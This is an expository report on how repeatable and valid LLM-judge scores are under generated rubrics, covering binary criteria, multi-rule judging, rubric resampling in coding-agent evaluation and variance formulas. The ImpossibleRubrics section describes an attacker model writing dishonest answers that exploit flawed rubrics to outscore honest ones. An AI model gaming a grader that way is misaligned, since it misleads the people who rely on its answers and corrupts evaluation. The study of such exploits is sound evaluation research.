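Dividing a score into yes-or-no marks can make it more repeatable because independent uncertainties partly cancel out. Suppose a judge is equally likely to give a 3 or a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The standard deviation of its score is 0.125 when the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1. If the judge instead marks ten equally weighted criteria and is equally likely to answer yes or no on two of them, the standard deviation is 0.07. The advantage disappears if the uncertain criteria have most of the weight.

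RubricsTree (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research system for testing health assistants, applies this idea to more than 100 medical criteria. A panel led by a physician developed the criteria from 4,000 user questions, so these are expert rubrics, not generated ones. For each question, a language model selects the relevant criteria. Their weights depend on the shape of the tree, because each branch splits its weight equally among the items directly below it. If the tree has two main branches, one with two criteria and the other with five, each criterion has a weight of 1/4 on the first branch and 1/10 on the second.

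Zhang, Li and colleagues compared RubricsTree with an earlier system in which the judge rated answers against broad principles. They varied the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, the wording of the prompt, the type of question and the judge, using four Gemini models. RubricsTree had a higher ICC between runs in all 19 settings. Its scores for individual answers also varied less between runs, so the higher ICC isn't due only to a wider spread between answers.

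The team concludes that the older system's instability is structural, because the gap remained at a temperature of 0.1. But sampling noise can still matter at that temperature, as it did for answer B in the earlier example.

RubricsTree also agreed much better than the older system with a separate panel of six experts, with an ICC of 0.876 compared with 0.291. When the team gave the health assistant false user data, RubricsTree lowered the score in at least 97% of cases, while the older system did so in 49% to 58%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of yes-or-no marks, because RubricsTree also has more specific criteria and more expert input. In a fairer test, the same judge would rate the same criteria on a scale.

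### One rule at a time or all at once

A judge can mark each criterion in a separate call or mark the whole list in one call, which is cheaper. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that the two methods often give different verdicts. Six judges checked the responses in 500 conversations against 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The study sampled each call five times at temperature 1.

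In one conversation on Liao and colleagues' project page, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the assistant suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking the rule against regulated advice when that was the only rule in the prompt, but found no violation when the prompt contained all 57 rules.

The presence of other rules significantly changed the verdicts on 37 to 45 of the 57 rules, depending on the judge. Almost all the changes made the verdicts more lenient. Many of the largest changes were on rules about style, such as being concise, but judges also became more lenient on the rule about preventing imminent harm.

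The team then checked whether the verdict on the whole list matched the separate verdicts. The list should count as broken if any rule is broken. The share of conversations that failed this check rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. When the judges had to mark every rule in one reply, their overall verdict almost always followed from those marks, so the marks themselves must have changed, and the mismatch wasn't simply due to errors in adding them up.

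Part of the increase could come simply from the number of rules. Suppose a judge given one rule at a time wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses on each, with independent errors. It would flag 4% of harmless responses with two rules but 68% with 57. If it then correctly found nothing wrong when given all 57 rules together, it would count as inconsistent most of the time. The rule-by-rule comparison doesn't have this problem, but neither measure shows which verdict is correct, because the conversations have no agreed right answers.

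Asking a judge to mark every rule before giving an overall verdict doesn't reliably make it more consistent. Compared with simpler prompts, this reduced inconsistency in three judges and increased it in two. Training a judge to match its separate verdicts helped, and so did rewriting the rules to state how they relate to each other.

Most rubrics have far fewer than 57 criteria, and a weighted fraction is less sensitive to a single changed mark than a test that fails on any violation. Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same conclusions about their judges whether the language models read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. But if a judge becomes more lenient as the list grows, a generator that writes longer rubrics could raise scores even if the answers stayed the same. A developer therefore can't treat scores from one call per criterion and scores from a single call as interchangeable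 without first comparing them on the same answers.

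## How much scores change when the rubric is generated again

Generating a new rubric can change an answer's score much more than scoring the answer again with the same rubric. In a November 2026 study of coding agents, scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated judgments. Averages over many tasks varied far less, so a stable benchmark result doesn't mean that individual scores are stable.

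### Rubrics written from a code repository

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, used generated rubrics to score patches, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Their tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in open-source Python projects. The benchmark normally runs tests on the patched program, but this method only reads the patch:

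1. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the project's files as they were before the fix. It writes about ten yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3.
2. GPT-5.4 reads the problem, the patch and the criteria, but not the weights, and marks each criterion.
3. Software computes the weighted fraction of criteria that the patch meets.

The method comes from *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), which used the scores to pick the best of several patches for the same task. Gerek and colleagues wanted to use the score as a measurement, so they defined it as an estimate of the weighted share of all the task's requirements that a patch satisfies. Nobody writes out all the requirements, and each rubric is a sample of them, much as the two bread rubrics each covered some of what a good answer could mention.

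A score can therefore be wrong because the rubric contains a poor sample of requirements, which the team calls item-sampling error, or because the judge marks a criterion incorrectly, which they call rating error. For this reason, they compare raw scores only between patches that share a rubric.

### Three rubrics, five judgments each

For 100 of the tasks, the team selected four patches each: the project's own fix (the reference patch) and the lowest-, median- and highest-scoring patches from coding systems. They independently generated three rubrics per task, and the judge scored each patch five times under each rubric.

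They calculated the two standard deviations as follows:

- **Within a rubric**, they took the standard deviation of a patch's five scores. The average was 0.0200.
- **Between rubrics**, they first averaged the five scores under each rubric, then took the standard deviation of the three averages. The average was 0.0814, or 4.06 times as large.

In both cases they averaged over each task's four patches and then over the tasks. A typical patch might have average scores of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.86 under the three rubrics, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.08.

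Judge noise adds almost nothing to the figure of 0.0814, because averaging five judgments reduces that noise from 0.02 to about 0.009. A standard deviation tends to come out too low when it is calculated from few values, and more so with three than with five, so the true ratio is probably a little above four.

Gerek and colleagues don't give a temperature for either model, saying only that the judge ran at the provider's default settings with no reasoning. OpenAI's default temperature is usually 1, so the judge probably sampled its marks. Greedy decoding would probably have reduced the 0.0200, as it did for most of Sunkavalli's essay judges, without much effect on the 0.0814. The ratio could therefore be even larger in a pipeline that samples the rubric and scores greedily.

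Turning on reasoning at medium effort instead raised the standard deviation within a rubric to 0.030. It also moved the five-run average score by more than 0.10 for 107 of the 400 patches. The experiment doesn't show which setting was more accurate.

### How far the rankings moved

The new rubrics changed the rankings as well as the scores:

| Measure | Same rubric, judged again | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
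| Average standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.0200 | 0.0814 |
| Pearson correlation between scores | 0.985 | 0.866 to 0.873 |
| Kendall's tau, four patches per task | 0.960 | 0.732 to 0.750 |
| Tasks with all four patches in the same order | 63 of 100 | 33 to 37 of 100 |

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.96 means that 98% of pairs are in the same order in both rankings, and a tau of 0.74 means that 87% are.

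These comparisons understate the effect of a new rubric. The 63 tasks kept the same order in all five runs, while the figures of 33 to 37 come from comparing only two rubrics at a time. The new-rubric rankings also use averages of five judgments, which removes most of the judge noise. The team chose the four patches to cover a wide range of scores, and patches with widely separated scores are easier to rank. For all 1,451 patches that coding systems submitted for these tasks, tau between rubrics was only 0.669 to 0.677.

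Across those submissions, a patch's score differed by about 0.11 on average between two rubrics, slightly less than one important criterion is worth. In the rubric that the team prints for a Django problem, the weights add up to 22, so a criterion with a weight of 3 is worth 0.14.

The three sets of rubrics looked much more alike than the scores they produced. They averaged 10.42, 10.47 and 10.44 criteria per task and divided the weight among four broad categories in almost the same proportions. A developer who checked only these features would have missed the variation in scores.

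The sample is not fully representative, because 44 of the 100 tasks came from a single project, the documentation tool Sphinx. The study also used only one generator and one judge.

### Passing and failing patches

The team also measured how well the scores separate patches that pass the benchmark's tests from patches that fail. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing patch for the same task, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

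On the 77 tasks that had both kinds of patch, the three sets of rubrics had average AUROCs of 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818. These differences could be due to chance. But AUROCs for individual tasks correlated at only 0.58 to 0.74 between sets, so a task's first rubric could separate the patches well and its second poorly.

### A test of what rubrics reward

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested whether generated rubrics reward dishonest answers. Each "environment" in their benchmark has a question and a few documents that don't support the requested answer, so an honest reply has to explain the problem.

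The test has four steps:

1. A rubric generator reads the question and the documents and writes a rubric with scores from 0 to 100. Its prompt doesn't mention that the question may be unanswerable.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, whether or not it is honest.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores this answer and a fixed honest answer under the rubric.
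4. Opus 5, now acting as a checker, compares the attacker's answer with a certificate, a list of what an honest answer must and must not claim.

A rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate but scores at least as high as the honest one.

One question asked for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, as a single percentage with no hedging. The documents contained no prevention trials and no such probability, but a rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

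Qin and colleagues tested 11 generators on 150 environments and on a harder set of 45. The table gives results for seven of them, with one rubric per environment:

| Rubric generator | Exploited, 150 environments | Exploited, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
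| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |

The stronger generators generally did better, but small gaps between neighbouring models could be due to chance. When the team turned the certificates into rubrics, the attacker exploited none of the 45, so sound rubrics are possible for the hard questions. The setup partly guarantees this result, because the checker uses the same certificates.

The rates also depend heavily on which model checks for violations. The team changed only this checker, keeping the same 45 rubrics written by Opus 5, the same attacks and the same judge scores. Opus 5 counted 15 rubrics as exploited, Gemini 3.8 Flash counted 30 and GPT-5.6-sol counted 34. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing generators under one checker than for estimating how often rubrics fail.

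They also describe attacks on rubrics. In a smaller test, a model wrote five answers to each of 18 questions without seeing the rubric. For 13 of the questions, at least one of the five answers was honest, and in all 13 cases the answer with the highest rubric score was honest.

### Drawing the rubrics again

The team sampled new rubrics for the whole hard set from each of three generators. An environment has a mixed result if the attacker exploited some of its rubrics but not others.

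| Rubric generator | Draws per environment | Exploited, single draw | Exploited, average of redraws | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 71% | 63.3% | 27 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 96% | 81.5% | 7 of 45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 98% | 82.2% | 12 of 45 |

With Opus 4.8, a test that used one rubric per environment could have gone either way in 60% of the hard set.

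All three rates fell, as one would expect from how the team chose the hard set. It contains environments in which the attacker had exploited at least two of three reference generators. Suppose there are 100 environments, and in each one the attacker can exploit half of all possible rubrics. After one draw, a researcher keeps the 50 environments with an exploited rubric, so the rate in this hard set is 100%. New draws bring the rate back to 50%, although the generator has not changed. This is called regression to the mean. Rates near 100% can also fall much further than they can rise.

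The number of draws affects the last column of the table. If the attacker exploits a share p of a generator's rubrics for one environment, the chance of a mixed result after k independent draws is

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

| Share of rubrics exploited | Mixed after 3 draws | Mixed after 6 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 97% |
| 80% | 48% | 74% |
| 90% | 27% | 47% |

Six draws therefore produce mixed results more often than three, even if the generator is just as consistent. So the 27 environments for Opus 4.8 don't show that its rubrics vary more than Haiku's.

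The test of GPT-5.6-sol was smaller, with three draws for each of 20 hard environments. The attacker exploited 7, 7 and 6 of the 20. Although these totals were close, the result changed between draws in three environments.

### How much of this comes from the rubric

The attacker reads each new rubric and writes a new answer for it, so generating the rubric again changes the answer too. The judge and the checker also add noise. The mixed results therefore reflect variation in the whole test, whereas Gerek and colleagues kept the patches fixed and changed only the rubric.

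When Qin and colleagues repeated the scoring with unchanged rubrics, 3 of 22 results (14%) still changed. If every generator had this much noise, about 20% of environments would have mixed results after three runs, or about 9 of 45 for Sonnet and Haiku and 4 of 20 for GPT-5.6-sol. After six runs, at most 37% would, or up to 17 of 45 for Opus 4.8. Only Opus 4.8, with 27 mixed results, is clearly above the number expected from noise. This noise estimate is very rough because it comes from only 22 environments, but it makes the three changes for GPT-5.6-sol weak evidence that the rubric had an effect.

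The honest answers give a cleaner comparison because their text never changed. In the first ten environments of the GPT-5.6-sol test, a new rubric moved the honest answer's score 2.8 to 5.0 times as much as repeated scoring did. Across all 20 environments, the ratio fell to between 1.8 and 2.2 and was no longer statistically significant. The team treats a twofold effect as unconfirmed, though it is in the same direction as the fourfold ratio for code patches, which is based on far more data.

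### Five rubrics with almost the same accuracy

Redrawing the rubric made much less difference in Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, a paper first published under the title *Auto-Rubric*. Their method produces one general rubric for all questions, using pairs of responses for which the preferred one is known:

1. A language model writes criteria that could explain the preference in one pair.
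2. A judge applies the criteria. If it picks the wrong response, the model revises them, up to ten times.
3. Software selects criteria that differ from one another in meaning, and stops when new pairs add little.
4. The model organises the remaining criteria under five headings, such as factual accuracy and clarity.

The team ran the whole process five times, each time with a different sample of preference pairs. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-32B as the judge, with the standard deviation over the five runs:

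| Benchmark | No rubric | Generated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.98% ± 0.08 | 93.75% ± 0.18 |
| RewardBench 2 | 75.62% ± 0.15 | 82.15% ± 0.35 |
| RM-Bench | 85.71% ± 0.11 | 88.05% ± 0.22 |
| JudgeBench | 75.68% ± 0.13 | 80.72% ± 0.31 |

With the smaller Qwen3-8B as the judge, the new rubrics roughly doubled the variation, but the largest standard deviation was still only 0.38 points. The judge sampled at a temperature of 0.7. On every benchmark except RM-Bench, it took a majority vote of five or ten verdicts, which reduces the random variation from the judge in these figures.

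### Why an average can stay still while scores move

Xie and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which can stay almost constant even if many verdicts change. Suppose that every rubric leads to the same verdict on 900 of 1,000 pairs of answers, and that each new rubric is equally likely to lead to either verdict on the other 100. Two rubrics will then disagree on about 50 pairs. Some of these changes correct a mistake and others introduce one, so the number of correct verdicts has a standard deviation of only 5, or half a percentage point of accuracy.

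This cancellation works best on large benchmarks, and JudgeBench is small. If the team used the usual 350 pairs, a standard deviation of 0.31 points equals about one pair. Deciding five of the pairs by independent coin flips would produce that much variation. The five runs' scores may have been close by chance, since a standard deviation from five values is imprecise, but more likely few verdicts on JudgeBench changed.

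Errors must also be independent to cancel out. Gerek and colleagues used a separate rubric for each task, so a good rubric for one task could offset a poor one for another. This helps explain why their average AUROC stayed between 0.818 and 0.842. Xie and colleagues used the same rubric for every pair, so a serious flaw in it could have skewed the whole benchmark in one direction.

The method probably prevents many such flaws. It tests criteria against known preferences before keeping them, and its broad criteria leave less room for variation than a list of requirements for one software problem. Harshness also matters less in this task, because it cancels out when a judge compares two responses.

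These results therefore don't contradict the findings on code patches. A developer comparing the average accuracy of judges may get nearly the same result with any of the five rubrics, but the score of a particular answer could still change from one rubric to another.

### Fixing the rubric in advance

The simplest way to stop scores from changing with the rubric is to generate it once and keep it. *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to convert a human-written rubric into a checklist of 20 items, with rules about what evidence the judge must quote. The software then locks the checklist and uses it for every answer. The judge marks each item 0, 1 or 2 at temperature zero, and a final step adjusts the scores to match the distribution of human scores.

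To test whether the wording of the original rubric mattered, the team compared three versions with the same meaning: the original, one in reverse order and one with different wording. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, agreement with human scores changed little between the versions. Several methods that gave the judge the rubric directly were more sensitive to these changes.

This is weaker evidence for locking than it seems, because the final adjustment can remove a shift in severity caused by new wording whether or not the software has locked the checklist. Hong and colleagues note that another method with a similar adjustment was also fairly stable. The measure was weighted kappa over a whole data set, which could stay the same even if individual essay scores changed.

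They also removed the locking step, so that the judge had to interpret the original rubric each time. Weighted kappa fell on all four data sets, by between 0.02 and 0.07. Each drop was less than two standard errors of the result without locking, so the benefit to validity is uncertain, and the main argument for locking is repeatability.

Converting the same rubric again can produce a different checklist. In three conversions with GPT-4o, the main qualities and the number of items stayed the same, but the prompt had specified how many qualities and items to produce. The evidence rules varied more. For one set of summaries, the number of items that required a quotation from a single sentence averaged 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Hong and colleagues don't report how scores differed between these checklists, so their results show the effect of keeping one checklist but not how much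 scores depend on which one is kept.

### Errors that a frozen rubric keeps

Freezing a rubric makes comparisons between systems more consistent because every answer to a question is judged by the same criteria. It also preserves any mistake in the rubric. If a developer froze the ivermectin rubric, the judge would keep rewarding "0.0%", and rerunning it would only reproduce the high score.

Some of the software rubrics had similar flaws. In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, one patch contained a stray line that stopped the program from loading. The rubric had no criterion for whether the code was valid, and the patch scored 0.943. Freezing this rubric would have given later patches with the same fault the same advantage.

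Other criteria were too specific. A rubric for Django, a web framework, required patches to use an internal variable from the reference patch, although the problem didn't call for it. Across the benchmark, passing patches that resembled the reference averaged 0.872, while passing patches written differently averaged 0.777. Overly specific criteria may explain part of this gap. If they do, a frozen set of rubrics would consistently favour systems that write code in the reference's style, and averaging over more tasks would not remove the bias.

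Generating several rubrics before choosing one can reveal criteria that appear only by chance, but not mistakes that the generator makes every time. It also uses budget that could go to repeated judgments. People can review a rubric before freezing it, but Gerek and colleagues point out that reading the criteria won't reveal what is missing. To find omissions, experts would have to list the task's requirements without seeing the generated rubric and then compare the two.

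## What fixed scoring hides when the rubric is sampled

A pipeline that samples a rubric and then scores greedily can give an answer the same score every time it reuses that rubric, but a very different score under another rubric. In Gerek and colleagues' data on code patches, removing all judge noise would lower the standard deviation of a single score only from 0.084 to 0.081, while averaging over four rubrics would halve it.

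### Pipelines that use this design

The clearest documented case is *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), whose system builds a rubric for one question in up to ten rounds. In each round, a language model proposes a criterion, writes pairs of answers that differ in whether they meet it, and compares the answers in each pair. The criterion stays only if the answer that meets it wins both of two comparisons.

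The model proposes criteria at a temperature of 0.7, but compares answers and checks them against the criteria at a temperature of 0. Two runs can therefore propose different criteria, and an early difference can grow because each proposal depends on the rubric so far. GPT-4.1-mini does the final scoring on benchmarks, but the paper's appendix lists no separate temperature for that step and doesn't explain the other settings.

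Hong and colleagues' RULERS has the same structure in practice, because its checklists varied between conversions while its judge marks at temperature zero.

Other papers use only part of the design. *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores each essay after a debate in which one model lists the essay's strengths and another its weaknesses. The debaters run at a high temperature and the judge at 0, "to reduce run-to-run variance". People wrote the rubric, so only the debate is sampled.

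*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini-3-Pro to write one rubric for each of 50,248 questions about images, and used judges at temperature 0. The judge that marks the criteria reads the answer and the criterion but doesn't see the image, so it can't detect when a criterion misstates a number in a chart. Rerunning the judge repeats the wrong mark.

*Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) splits the grading of creative work in a similar way. One model extracts evidence from the work, and judge models score that evidence, both at a temperature of 0.2. Repeated scores for the same evidence had a variance below 0.2 at every temperature tested, up to 0.8. That variance excludes any change in score that extracting the evidence again would cause.

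*OpenRubrics* does the opposite when it evaluates answers, writing the rubric at temperature 0 and sampling the judge at 0.7. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also uses temperature 0 to condense rubrics of 20 to 30 items into two to five broader ones. These examples are too few and too mixed to show that sampling the rubric and fixing the scoring is the usual choice.

Writing the rubric greedily doesn't remove the problem either. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats a generator as a probability distribution over rubrics, from which a developer can draw samples or take a single estimate. A greedy rubric is one such estimate, so the developer gets the same criteria each time but can't see what other likely rubrics would have included.

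### Why developers might choose it

Sampling can bring in criteria that a single rubric would miss. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) merges criteria from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In an earlier pilot with 75 questions, the two models' rubrics together covered the content of answers from many other models. Two different models probably add more variety than two samples from one model. In the RubricBench experiments, sampling 32 rubrics instead of four didn't make GPT-4o-mini more accurate.

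Scoring is also cheap once the rubric exists. In Gerek and colleagues' study, generating a rubric cost a median of $0.25 and judging a patch about half a cent. A developer can reuse a stored rubric for every answer to the same question, and greedy scoring needs only one judgment per answer.

The third reason is a reproducible record, which matters most when scores affect people. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) tested automatic grading of programming notebooks by marking 23 students' homework five times with each of four OpenAI models. GPT-4.1, which allows a temperature of zero, gave 65% of the students the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than one point. GPT-5, which requires a temperature of at least 1, gave only 13% of the students the same total every time, and one student's total varied by five points. The paper advises against grading with models that don't support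 a low temperature unless there are further stability checks and human review.

These models differ in more than temperature, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of temperature. Even with GPT-4.1, about a third of the students' totals changed at least once. A developer can keep a reliable record by saving the rubric and every mark, even if the judge wouldn't give the same marks again.

### The four parts of a score

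Take the bread question again, with its two rubrics. The short answer about yeast scored 0.80 under the first and 0.50 under the second. Suppose a longer answer also explains that gluten traps the gas, but exceeds fifty words and doesn't mention warmth. It scores 0.80 and 0.90:

| Answer | First rubric | Second rubric | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Longer answer | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
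| Average | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

For answer i, rubric r and judgment k, the score is a sum:

Y_irk = μ + a_i + b_r + c_ir + e_irk

- μ is the overall average, 0.75 here.
- a_i is the answer effect. The longer answer is 0.10 above the average and the short one 0.10 below.
- b_r is the rubric effect, or how generous a rubric is to all answers. The first rubric adds 0.05 and the second subtracts 0.05.
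- c_ir is the rubric-by-answer interaction, or how much a rubric favours one answer in particular. The first rubric adds 0.10 to the short answer and takes 0.10 from the longer one, and the second does the reverse.
- e_irk is judge noise, which is zero in this example.

This approach comes from generalizability theory, a branch of test statistics that estimates how much a score would change under other equally acceptable conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language-model ratings, with prompts and models as the conditions. The paper separates relative error, which changes the order of the answers, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that affect every answer equally. In the bread example, the interaction is relative error and the rubric effect adds to absolute error.

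### The variance of a score and of a difference

Suppose a developer draws R rubrics for a question, has the judge score each answer K times under each rubric, and averages all the scores. Let σ²_b, σ²_c and σ²_e be the variances of the rubric effect, the interaction and the judge noise. If the draws are independent, the variance of an answer's average score is

Var(score) = (σ²_b + σ²_c) / R + σ²_e / (RK)

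Extra judgments reduce only the last term. Extra rubrics reduce all of them.

To compare two answers, the developer subtracts one average from the other. If both answers share the same rubrics, b_r appears in both averages and cancels:

Var(difference, shared rubrics) = 2σ²_c / R + 2σ²_e / (RK)

If each answer has its own rubrics, the rubric effect remains:

Var(difference, separate rubrics) = 2(σ²_b + σ²_c) / R + 2σ²_e / (RK)

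Sharing a rubric is therefore always at least as good for a comparison as using separate ones, but it can't remove the interaction. The two bread answers tie under the first rubric, while the longer one wins by 0.40 under the second. A developer who had only the first rubric would get a tie every time they ran the judge.

### A worked budget

We can put Gerek and colleagues' standard deviations into the first formula. The standard deviation between rubrics, 0.0814, combines the rubric effect and the interaction, and the standard deviation within a rubric, 0.0200, is the judge noise.

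With one rubric and one judgment, the standard deviation of a score is √(0.0814² + 0.0200²), or 0.084. The rubric accounts for 94% of the variance. The table compares ways to improve on this, with approximate costs for a task with 15 patches at the prices above:

| Rubrics | Judgments per rubric | Standard deviation of a score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.084 | $0.33 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.082 | $0.55 |
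| 1 | Unlimited | 0.081 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 0.058 | $0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.042 | $1.30 |

The second, fourth and fifth rows use the same number of judgments, so their costs differ only because of the rubrics. A developer can work out the most economical number of judgments per rubric by minimising variance for a given cost. For n answers per question, it is

K = (σ_e / σ_r) × √(cost of a rubric / (n × cost of a judgment))

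where σ_r is the standard deviation between rubrics. With 15 patches, K comes to 0.45, so one judgment per rubric is best and any spare money should go to more rubrics. With a single patch, a rubric costs 50 times as much as a judgment, but K is still only 1.7.

A developer can make fewer judge calls by merging the rubrics into one list. The two bread rubrics each have a total weight of 10, so the merged list of eight criteria gives the short answer 13 of 20 points, or 0.65, the average of its two separate scores. Listing yeast, carbon dioxide and gluten only once each, with the higher of their two weights, lowers the score slightly to 8 of 13 points, or 0.62. Liao and colleagues found that longer lists can make a judge more lenient, so merged scores need checking against separate ones.

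The budget applies to score levels, not rankings. If two patches share one rubric and get one judgment each, the standard deviation of their difference would be 0.028 if the whole 0.0814 came from the rubric effect, and 0.119 if it all came from the interaction. New rubrics reordered the patches more than reruns did, so the interaction can't be zero, but the two published deviations aren't enough to calculate its size.

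Reruns can also make a judge look more consistent than these averages suggest. In all five of Gerek and colleagues' judgments, 275 of the 400 patches got the same total. A developer who tests repeatability only on good answers will underestimate judge noise. Among patches from coding systems, the average standard deviation was 0.012 for those originally scored between 0.8 and 1.0, and 0.034 for those between 0.4 and 0.6.

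### A perfect judge would still depend on the rubric

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 answers to science questions, each with a ten-item checklist and known correct marks. A standard testing formula treats the ten items as a random sample of all possible checklist items and estimates how often the pass or fail result would be the same if every item were used. Applied to the correct marks, the formula estimated 75% to 85% agreement, depending on the pass mark. Even a judge that made no mistakes would therefore misclassify many answers, because ten items are a small sample.

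Rubric generators probably give more consistent scores than random sampling would, since they tend to include the most important requirements every time. If a patch met 80% of all requirements and a rubric had ten equally weighted criteria drawn at random, the score would have a standard deviation of 0.126. The average standard deviation for code patches was 0.081. Patches that meet almost every requirement also lower that average, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the rubrics had in common.

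### How greedy scoring turns noise into a fixed error

In the variance formulas, judge noise averages out because each judgment is a new draw. Under greedy decoding there are no new draws. The judge resolves every doubt the same way each time, and the score differs from the judge's own average by a fixed amount, d_ir:

greedy score = average of sampled scores + d_ir

In the earlier example, the judge gave the gluten criterion a 40% probability of being met. Sampled scores averaged 0.88 and the greedy score was 0.80, so d is −0.08. Gluten has a weight of 4 in the second rubric. With the same 40% probability, sampled scores would average 0.66 and the greedy score would be 0.50, so d would be −0.16.

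Averaging the greedy scores over both rubrics leaves an error of −0.12. The two errors don't cancel because both rubrics have a gluten criterion and the judge answers "not met" both times. Sampling more rubrics would reduce the part of d that varies by rubric, but not the error from always resolving the judge's uncertainty in the same direction.

These errors are measured against the judge's own average, which may be wrong. The short answer doesn't mention gluten, so the greedy "not met" is correct and the 40% is the mistake. Greedy decoding can therefore be more accurate than sampling. In the RAR² experiments, greedy verdicts agreed less with experts, but the amount of reasoning may also have differed between the two settings. Reruns can't show which method is more accurate in either case, because they contain no information about d.

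Raising the temperature of a judge that seems stable shows how uncertain its marks are. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), Gemini Flash-Lite graded computer-science exams, and its marks never changed at temperature 0. With five reruns at 0.5, the median standard deviation was 0.65 points, and 22% of the marks had a standard deviation above one point. At 0.7, the figures were 0.76 points and 32%. The paper concludes that sampling adds variance without any gain, which is a good reason not to use one sampled mark as the grade. But a few sampled reruns would help a teacher find the marks that need human review.

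In Zhu's pilot with 20 answers, the judge gave the same scores in two runs, so the reliability coefficient was 1.000, as it would be for any judge that never changes its scores. In the main test, comparing the judge's marks with the correct ones showed errors that rerunning the judge could not. The judge accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer could address more than a quarter of the errors by rewriting those five items.

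A judge's severity is another fixed error. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimates that differences in severity between judges contributed roughly 100 times as much variance as the remaining noise on two benchmarks. A developer needs other judges or human scores to detect severity.

### What repeated judgments can promise

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much more reliable a score becomes when it is the average of K judgments. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives it as

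ρ_K = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the reliability of one judgment. If ρ is 0.5, four judgments give 0.8 and nine give 0.9. This is equivalent to the reliability formula that Yin and colleagues used to filter criteria.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports an ICC of 0.575 for one GPT-4o-mini judgment and 0.774 for one GPT-4.1-mini judgment when the models scored single answers from 1 to 10 at temperature 1. To reach 0.9, a developer would need to average seven judgments from GPT-4o-mini or three from GPT-4.1-mini.

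If all the judgments use one rubric, however, the formula counts the interaction as a real difference between answers. An answer that the rubric happens to favour gets a high score on every rerun. The reliability that reruns measure is

(σ²_a + σ²_c) / (σ²_a + σ²_c + σ²_e)

where σ²_a is the variance of the answer effect. The correlation between scores under two independently drawn rubrics is lower:

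σ²_a / (σ²_a + σ²_c + σ²_e)

Suppose the interaction has a standard deviation of 0.08 and the judge noise 0.02. The results depend on how much the answers differ in quality:

| Standard deviation of the answer effect | Reliability from reruns | Reliability with a new rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.48 |

When the answers are close in quality, the judge looks almost perfectly reliable on reruns, but a new rubric would give a substantially different order. Averaging over four rubrics would raise reliability from 0.48 to 0.79.

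The formula also assumes that the judgments are interchangeable and their errors independent. These assumptions are reasonable for repeated samples from one judge under one prompt, but less so for a panel of different models, which can share mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* models a panel's votes as correlated. If each of three judges is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 71% of the time when the correlation is 0.5.

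Averaging also leaves a judge's severity unchanged, so Sunkavalli recommends spending on repeated calls for stability and on human-scored essays for accuracy.

### How many votes a verdict needs

*The Coin Flip Judge?* directly estimates how many votes a pairwise comparison needs. Its two judges compared a pair of answers to each of 29 questions 50 times at temperature 1. The study then drew smaller sets of votes from the 50 and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single vote matched 86.6% of the time.

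| Questions | Votes for a 90% match | Votes for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with few changed verdicts | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with many changed verdicts | 15 | More than 50 |

According to the paper's abstract, 15 votes are enough for a 95% match on the difficult questions, but in the detailed results, 15 votes are enough for a 90% match and a 95% match takes more than 50.

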